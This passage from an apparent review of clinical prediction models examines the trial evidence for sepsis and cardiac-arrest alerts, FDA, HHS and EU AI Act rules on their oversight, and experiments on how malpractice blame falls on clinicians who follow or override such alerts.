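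The method also allows effects to differ between systems. For deaths, Yin and colleagues' central estimate of the standard deviation of these effects is 0.275 on the logarithmic scale. If the average odds ratio were 1, the true ratios for most systems would lie between 0.58 and 1.71 (e^(±1.96 × 0.275)). Two trials are too few to estimate the average precisely when systems vary this much.

The SCREEN trial alone gives a risk ratio of 0.85, with a range from 0.77 to 0.93. When Yin and colleagues added it to their network meta-analysis, the odds ratio for rule-based alerts was 0.86, but the range was still 0.53 to 1.41. A precise result for one system in five hospitals leaves a lot of doubt about how another system would perform elsewhere. The results of the single trials all fall within the wide pooled ranges, so the pooled figures don't contradict them.

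The result depends on how reviewers group the trials. Rule-based alerts seemed to have an advantage until Yin and colleagues linked duplicate reports, removed unrelated technologies and redefined the groups. An older meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, reached a far more confident conclusion. It found 29% fewer deaths with automated sepsis alerts (uncertainty range 19% to 38%), and a bigger reduction with machine learning than with simple rules. But it included only six randomised trials and interpreted them using the pooled result of 30 non-randomised studies as its starting assumption. Any bias in those studies, such as confounding by response, therefore carried over into its estimate. The newer review is less useful to a hospital that wants a recommendation, but it reflects more accurately what the trials can support.

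### Features of the positive trials

| Trial | Who saw the output | Expected response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Nurse and physician | Acknowledge, assess, treat if needed | Fewer deaths after adjustment, some harms |
| CONCERN | Nurses and physicians | Share awareness of the risk | Fewer deaths |
| Virginia | Staff who looked at the display | Passive display | No benefit found |
| Thai emergency department | Emergency clinicians | Treat sepsis promptly | More antibiotics on time |
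| US emergency department | Clinicians and a pharmacist | Speed up antibiotics | Antibiotics 42 minutes sooner |
| Taiwan | Physician | Physician decides | Fewer deaths |
| MASAI | One or two radiologists | Read the image | More cancers found, less reading |

In every positive trial, the model's output reached someone who could order treatment or was in direct contact with someone who could, and a clinician then decided what to do. Several trials also gave clinicians information they might not otherwise have had in time, such as a nurse's unspoken worry or a risk hidden in a heart tracing. The Virginia display had no prompt to alert anyone when a patient's risk changed. These findings fit the observational studies, where hospitals with planned responses tended to report better results.

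None of the trials randomised these features, though. Patients in the comparison group had neither the alert nor the response that came with it, so each trial tested the two together. To separate their effects, a hospital group could assign wards to alerts alone, additional nursing rounds alone, both or neither. If wards with both did no better than wards with the rounds alone, the model would be adding nothing.

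Seven trials are also too few to learn much from comparing them. They differ in country, disease, model, staffing and outcome, but they will always have some features in common, and it is easy to pick out the ones that make sense afterwards. Kollef and colleagues sent their alerts straight to a rapid response team, which seems like a strong arrangement, yet their trial is one of two in a pooled estimate that shows no clear benefit. The three trials that reported fewer deaths were also large, with about 60,000, 60,000 and 16,000 patients, and a small trial of an equally good arrangement would probably have missed the effect.

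These trials can show that a model and a clinician together do better than usual care, but not whether clinicians made the model's output safer by reviewing it or merely passed it on. This is because no trial had a group in which treatment followed automatically from a score, and MASAI had no group in which the program read images alone. Researchers have so far studied that question mainly in experiments, often with written cases.

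### A trial with no required response

VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial at four Korean university hospitals, comes closer to testing the model by itself. It uses DeepCARS, the cardiac arrest model from the two Korean observational studies. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which the rapid response team reviews patients with an alert and staff are advised to reassess them, but nobody has to act. The hospitals add no staff, and each hospital's threshold gives about as many alerts as its existing warning system did. If cardiac arrests fall under these conditions, the fall is more likely to be due to a better score than to extra staff.

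Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the researchers expect the first results in 2027. The main comparison includes every patient whose score crosses the threshold, even those from the period when the scores were hidden. This avoids the confounding by response that weakened the earlier study at Inha University Hospital.

VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, has employees among the authors and hosts the trial's database. The protocol limits the company's influence. VUNO's staff can't read the outcome data before the database closes, outside statisticians analyse the results without knowing which group is which, and Inha University Hospital is the official sponsor. The trial was also registered a month before recruitment began, unlike the Inha study. The academic investigators will consult the wider study group when interpreting the findings, so VUNO's employees may still influence how the paper presents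 them.

Randomisation also can't do much to balance the differences between the hospitals, because four hospitals can switch over in only 24 orders. The protocol required that hospitals had never used DeepCARS, but Park and colleagues had already studied the model's alerts on the wards at Inha, one of the four. If staff there learned anything from those alerts, Inha's period without them is no longer ordinary care.

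The biggest risk to VITAL-MD is that too few patients will have a cardiac arrest. The researchers assumed that 6.7% of flagged patients would have one under usual care and that the model would cut this to 4.0%, so they planned for about 7,000 flagged patients. In the earlier Inha study, only about 1.6% of flagged patients had an arrest on the ward. If the rate in VITAL-MD is similar, detecting the same 40% reduction would take about four and a half times as many patients, and the trial could miss a benefit of that size.

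## Legal duties and experiments on blame

Regulators place most of the legal duties for a prediction model on its developer and some on the hospital. Clinicians' main role in the rules is to check the output, but patients can sue them if the check fails.

### Why the FDA treats a sepsis alert as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

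1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

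The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the inputs, method, underlying data and validation results in plain language. It also recommends that the output show problems with the individual patient's data, such as missing values. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and it fails the test partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the suggestion.

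Better explanations would not exempt a sepsis alert. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion for exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. It reasons that urgency increases automation bias, which it takes to include failing to act because no alert came. The experimental evidence that urgency has this effect is limited. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made errors from automation bias larger but not more frequent.

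The FDA's examples of devices include sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. How far ahead a model predicts can also determine whether the agency enforces its device requirements. The FDA does not intend to enforce them for a program that estimates the risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

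Many models fall between these cases. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not defined "time critical", so a model that predicts kidney injury several days after an operation might or might not count. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual for changes of this size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but the FDA still listed it as final in September.

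The FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis model from Bayesian Health, the company that develops TREWS, on 30 April. The model uses 115 items from the electronic record and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High". The agency found it "substantially equivalent" to an earlier product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The new model monitors adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Substantial equivalence is a legal finding and does not mean that the two products would flag the same patients.

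Under the terms of the clearance, clinicians should not use the flag as the sole basis for deciding that a patient has sepsis. The human review this requires makes sense as a check of the patient rather than of the model's reasoning. The FDA regulates such alerts because clinicians may not have time to check them, but a nurse who has no time to review 115 inputs can still examine the patient and take a new pulse.

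### Plans for changing a cleared model

The FDA took 420 days to clear Bayesian Health's model, according to *K250680 Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*. If every retraining needed a new application and each clearance took that long, a developer could not keep up with changes in patients and practice.

A developer can avoid this by agreeing a predetermined change control plan with the agency. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. The developer can then make the listed changes without applying again.

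A plan can cover changes at a single hospital as well as updates for all customers, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The developer must follow the plan exactly and keep the model's intended use. Suppose a plan allows retraining on a hospital's records from the past two years if the new version finds at least 65% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set. A version that finds 63% would not qualify. If the FDA had cleared the model only for adults, a version for children would need a new application, however well it performed.

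Bayesian Health's device has no authorised plan, according to the same database entry. The manufacturer must also review, approve and document design changes that do not need the agency's approval. If a hospital's data team finds that the model misses too many older patients, it can report the problem but should not retrain the model on its own. The hospital can still decide who receives the flag and how quickly that person should see the patient.

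### What developers must disclose

A hospital's data team needs to know what a model was built to predict and which patients' data it was built on. The federal health IT rules called HTI-1 require some developers to provide this information. The rules are part of a certification program run by ASTP (also known as ONC), the federal office behind the hospital surveys. The program is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

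The rules cover predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of a certified product. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a definition that covers any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction or recommendation, which includes both simple regressions and deep-learning models. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide a description of each tool, often called a model card. It must cover the tool's intended use, unsuitable uses, training and test data, and any use of demographic data, among other items, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Users must be able to access a plain-language version from the software.

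A hospital that builds its own model, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch, has to write its own description of it because no outside developer supplies a model card.

ASTP has proposed removing the model-card requirement. Its HTI-5 proposal would also drop 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It was still a proposal in late August 2026. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the change to the rules on predictive tools would apply as soon as a final rule took effect.

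The agency's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compares the cards to nutrition labels.

The agency may be right that few bedside clinicians find the cards useful. A card describes a model in general, so it would not have helped the doctors at Duke who asked why the model had flagged their patient. But it could be much more useful to a data team. A hospital that knew before installation how Epic had defined sepsis for version 1 would have had a reason to distrust the published AUROC.

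Without the requirement, a hospital could still use its contract to ask for the information. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a small independent hospital has less bargaining power. The survey figures suggest that small independent hospitals are also less likely to test the model for themselves.

### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

Hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Since 1 May 2025, the law has expressly covered discrimination through decision-support tools, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

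The hospital has two continuing duties, according to the copy of the federal regulations on CustomsMobile in February 2026. It must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure any of those characteristics. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule also covers tools that don't use AI, such as flowcharts, formulas and calculators, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

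A sepsis model that uses the patient's age therefore falls under the rule. In the Boston-area test, Epic's version 2 had much lower specificity in older patients than in younger ones. This gap does not prove discrimination, because older patients more often have illnesses that resemble sepsis, and removing age from the model could make it miss more sepsis cases among them. But a hospital that knew of the gap and never considered whether older patients were receiving unnecessary antibiotics would find it harder to claim that it had made reasonable efforts.

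The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that much depends on that word. A small rural hospital has too few sepsis cases to check each ethnic group separately, but it could ask the developer for results from larger hospitals and review its own missed cases.

The two sets of federal rules currently work together, because model cards show hospitals whether a tool uses demographic data. If ASTP removes the cards, hospitals will still have to identify such tools but will lose one guaranteed source of the information they need.

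### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with human review more directly. A sepsis model will usually count as high-risk under the Act, because EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess diagnostic software of this kind.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override it or stop the system.

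Article 26 sets out the duties of the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer:

- follow the developer's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities if it appears to put patients at risk
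- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months

The requirement for authority would affect a European hospital that copied Duke's workflow for Sepsis Watch. At Duke, the nurse who saw the score could not overrule the model, and the doctor who could did not see the app. The European hospital would have to decide which of them would oversee the system, and probably change that person's job.

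These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for standalone high-risk systems, which are not part of a regulated product, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm CMS. The Act's list of standalone uses includes emergency patient triage, so a developer whose model ranks patients in an emergency department needs to check whether the earlier date applies.

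Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the technical standards developers need to demonstrate compliance were not going to be ready in time. That is a good reason to delay a developer's formal assessment, but a weaker reason to delay a hospital's duty to train the people who oversee a model, since hospitals can do that without a technical standard. The experiments on automation bias suggest that hospitals should not wait. EU device law continues to apply in the meantime.

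### Who is the developer after local retraining?

The rules assume that one party makes a model and another uses it.

| Rule | Developer | Hospital | Clinician | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Obtain clearance and control design changes | Few direct duties | Not to rely on the flag alone, under the label | In force, explained by non-binding guidance |
| Advance change plan | Write the plan and follow it | Supply local data if the plan needs them | None | Available but optional |
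| Health IT disclosure | Describe predictive tools | None | None | In force, with removal proposed |
| Section 1557 | None as a supplier | Identify tools and reduce discrimination | Usually none as hospital staff | In force |
| AI Act | Design for human oversight | Appoint overseers, monitor and keep logs | Oversee the system if appointed | From August 2028 for medical devices |

Local retraining disrupts this division. At Mass General Brigham, for example, Epic designed the model but hospital staff trained it, so their work produced the parameters used to calculate each patient's score.

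If a cleared device's change plan covers local retraining, the developer remains responsible for the retraining method even if hospital staff carry out some of the steps. A hospital that retrains a cleared device outside any plan has changed the product the FDA reviewed and may have taken on the manufacturer's role. The developer could reasonably say that it never tested that version, and the hospital could reply that the developer supplied the retraining tools and encouraged customers to use them.

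Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. Changes that the original provider planned and covered in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A developer could therefore protect its customers by including local retraining in that assessment. Otherwise, a hospital that retrains the model to correct a poor fit to its own patients could take on the provider's duties.

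This could discourage useful work. Moving a threshold or correcting an intercept changes a model much less than retraining does, but the legal effect may depend on how the developer built the product. If the product lets the hospital choose the score that raises an alert, changing that score is ordinary use. If it displays only a fixed "high risk" flag, changing the threshold behind the flag modifies the device.

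Retraining also makes the developer's description of the training data out of date and may change the differences between patient groups. The hospital needs to write its own description and repeat its checks for discrimination, even if the developer did both for the original model.

### Malpractice when a clinician follows or overrides a model

To win a malpractice suit in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused an injury. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this test to scenarios in which a doctor receives a treatment recommendation from an AI system. Four of the scenarios end in an injury.

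| The AI recommends | The doctor | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, correctly | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care, wrongly for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Non-standard care, correctly | Rejects it | No |
| Non-standard care, wrongly | Follows it | Yes |

A doctor's liability depends on whether they gave standard care, not on whether the AI was right. Price and colleagues conclude that doctors are safest legally when they use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. If every doctor did this, patients would lose much of the potential benefit, because a model helps most when it changes a decision.

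A sepsis alert usually prompts a doctor to assess the patient rather than give an unusual treatment, so a doctor who ignores a true alert is closest to the first row. Dismissing an alert is not necessarily careless. In the 10,000-stay example, if reviewers dismiss 768 false alerts and 24 true ones, they are right 97% of the time, but any court case would be about one of the 24. A doctor who examined the patient, recorded why infection seemed unlikely and arranged another check has a much better defence than one who only dismissed the alert. The SCCM guidelines would also support a decision to hold off antibiotics after such an assessment, provided the patient was not in shock.

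Following an alert can also cause harm, for example if a doctor gives antibiotics to a patient with a known allergy to them. The alert would be a poor excuse, because it concerned the risk of sepsis and not the choice of drug. The absence of an alert is also a poor excuse for overlooking obvious signs, because a patient can have sepsis without triggering one.

Patients can also sue the hospital, for instance if it never tested the model or ignored nurses' reports that it was failing. They may also have a claim against the developer for a defective product. The contract between the hospital and the developer may determine who ultimately pays. The FDA does not evaluate liability warranties when it clears a device, so clearance does not settle that question.

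### Experiments on blame

Jurors may not reason as Price and colleagues do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor. Jurors may therefore consider the AI's advice itself as well as whether the doctor provided standard care.

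Radiologists face a more specific risk, because the program's finding may remain on file beside their own. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
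|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants were considerably more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality, but an AI that had also missed it did not clearly protect the radiologist. In the brain-bleed case, participants were less likely to side with the patient when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

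A doctor who missed a case of sepsis after an alert would probably look bad in the same way, although the experiment did not test this. The hospital's records could help the doctor. If four in five alerts at that threshold are false, jurors should hear this before they judge a doctor for dismissing one, but the hospital can only give them that figure if it has measured the alert's positive predictive value (PPV).

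In vignette studies published in June 2026, participants held hospitals more responsible for missed diagnoses that involved AI, unless physicians were interactively involved. This suggests that people expect hospitals to take responsibility for AI that operates without a physician's involvement. It also gives hospitals a questionable incentive to involve physicians, since doing so could reduce the hospital's blame even if the physician lacked the time or information to catch the error. The finding does not show that involving physicians made missed diagnoses less likely.

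None of these experiments can predict a verdict, because participants read a short summary, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages, because random assignment makes it likely that the change in the story caused the difference in answers.

### Should the clinician carry final responsibility?

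The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, holds that a physician who uses AI is ultimately responsible for that use (*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, 2024). There are good arguments for this. The doctor can examine the patient, order another test and refuse a bad recommendation, and a patient needs to know who is in charge of the treatment. Shared responsibility also makes it easier for each party to assume that another has checked, and a doctor who could blame the model would have less reason to look closely.

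The main objection is that clinicians would take the blame for faults they could not have found. Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied Sepsis Watch with Watkins, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails.

Much of the evidence supports her concern. Ward doctors do not choose the outcome label or the threshold, and they cannot see a broken data feed or a gradual loss of accuracy. In the first experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. A rule that makes these clinicians responsible for the model's errors will not help them detect more errors.

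It could also make their review worse. If doctors expect more blame for dismissing a true alert than for treating a false one, the safest course for them is to act on every alert, which would remove the benefit of having a reviewer.

The objection does not excuse careless work at the bedside. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert without seeing the patient or reading his chart should answer for that decision, even if the model is a poor one, because she had the information and the authority to act. But suppose a software update stops the breathing rate from reaching the model, and no alert appears for a patient whose early signs are subtle. If the doctor assessed him with reasonable care, blaming her would not repair the data feed. The hospital and the developer, unlike her, could have tested the feed after the update.
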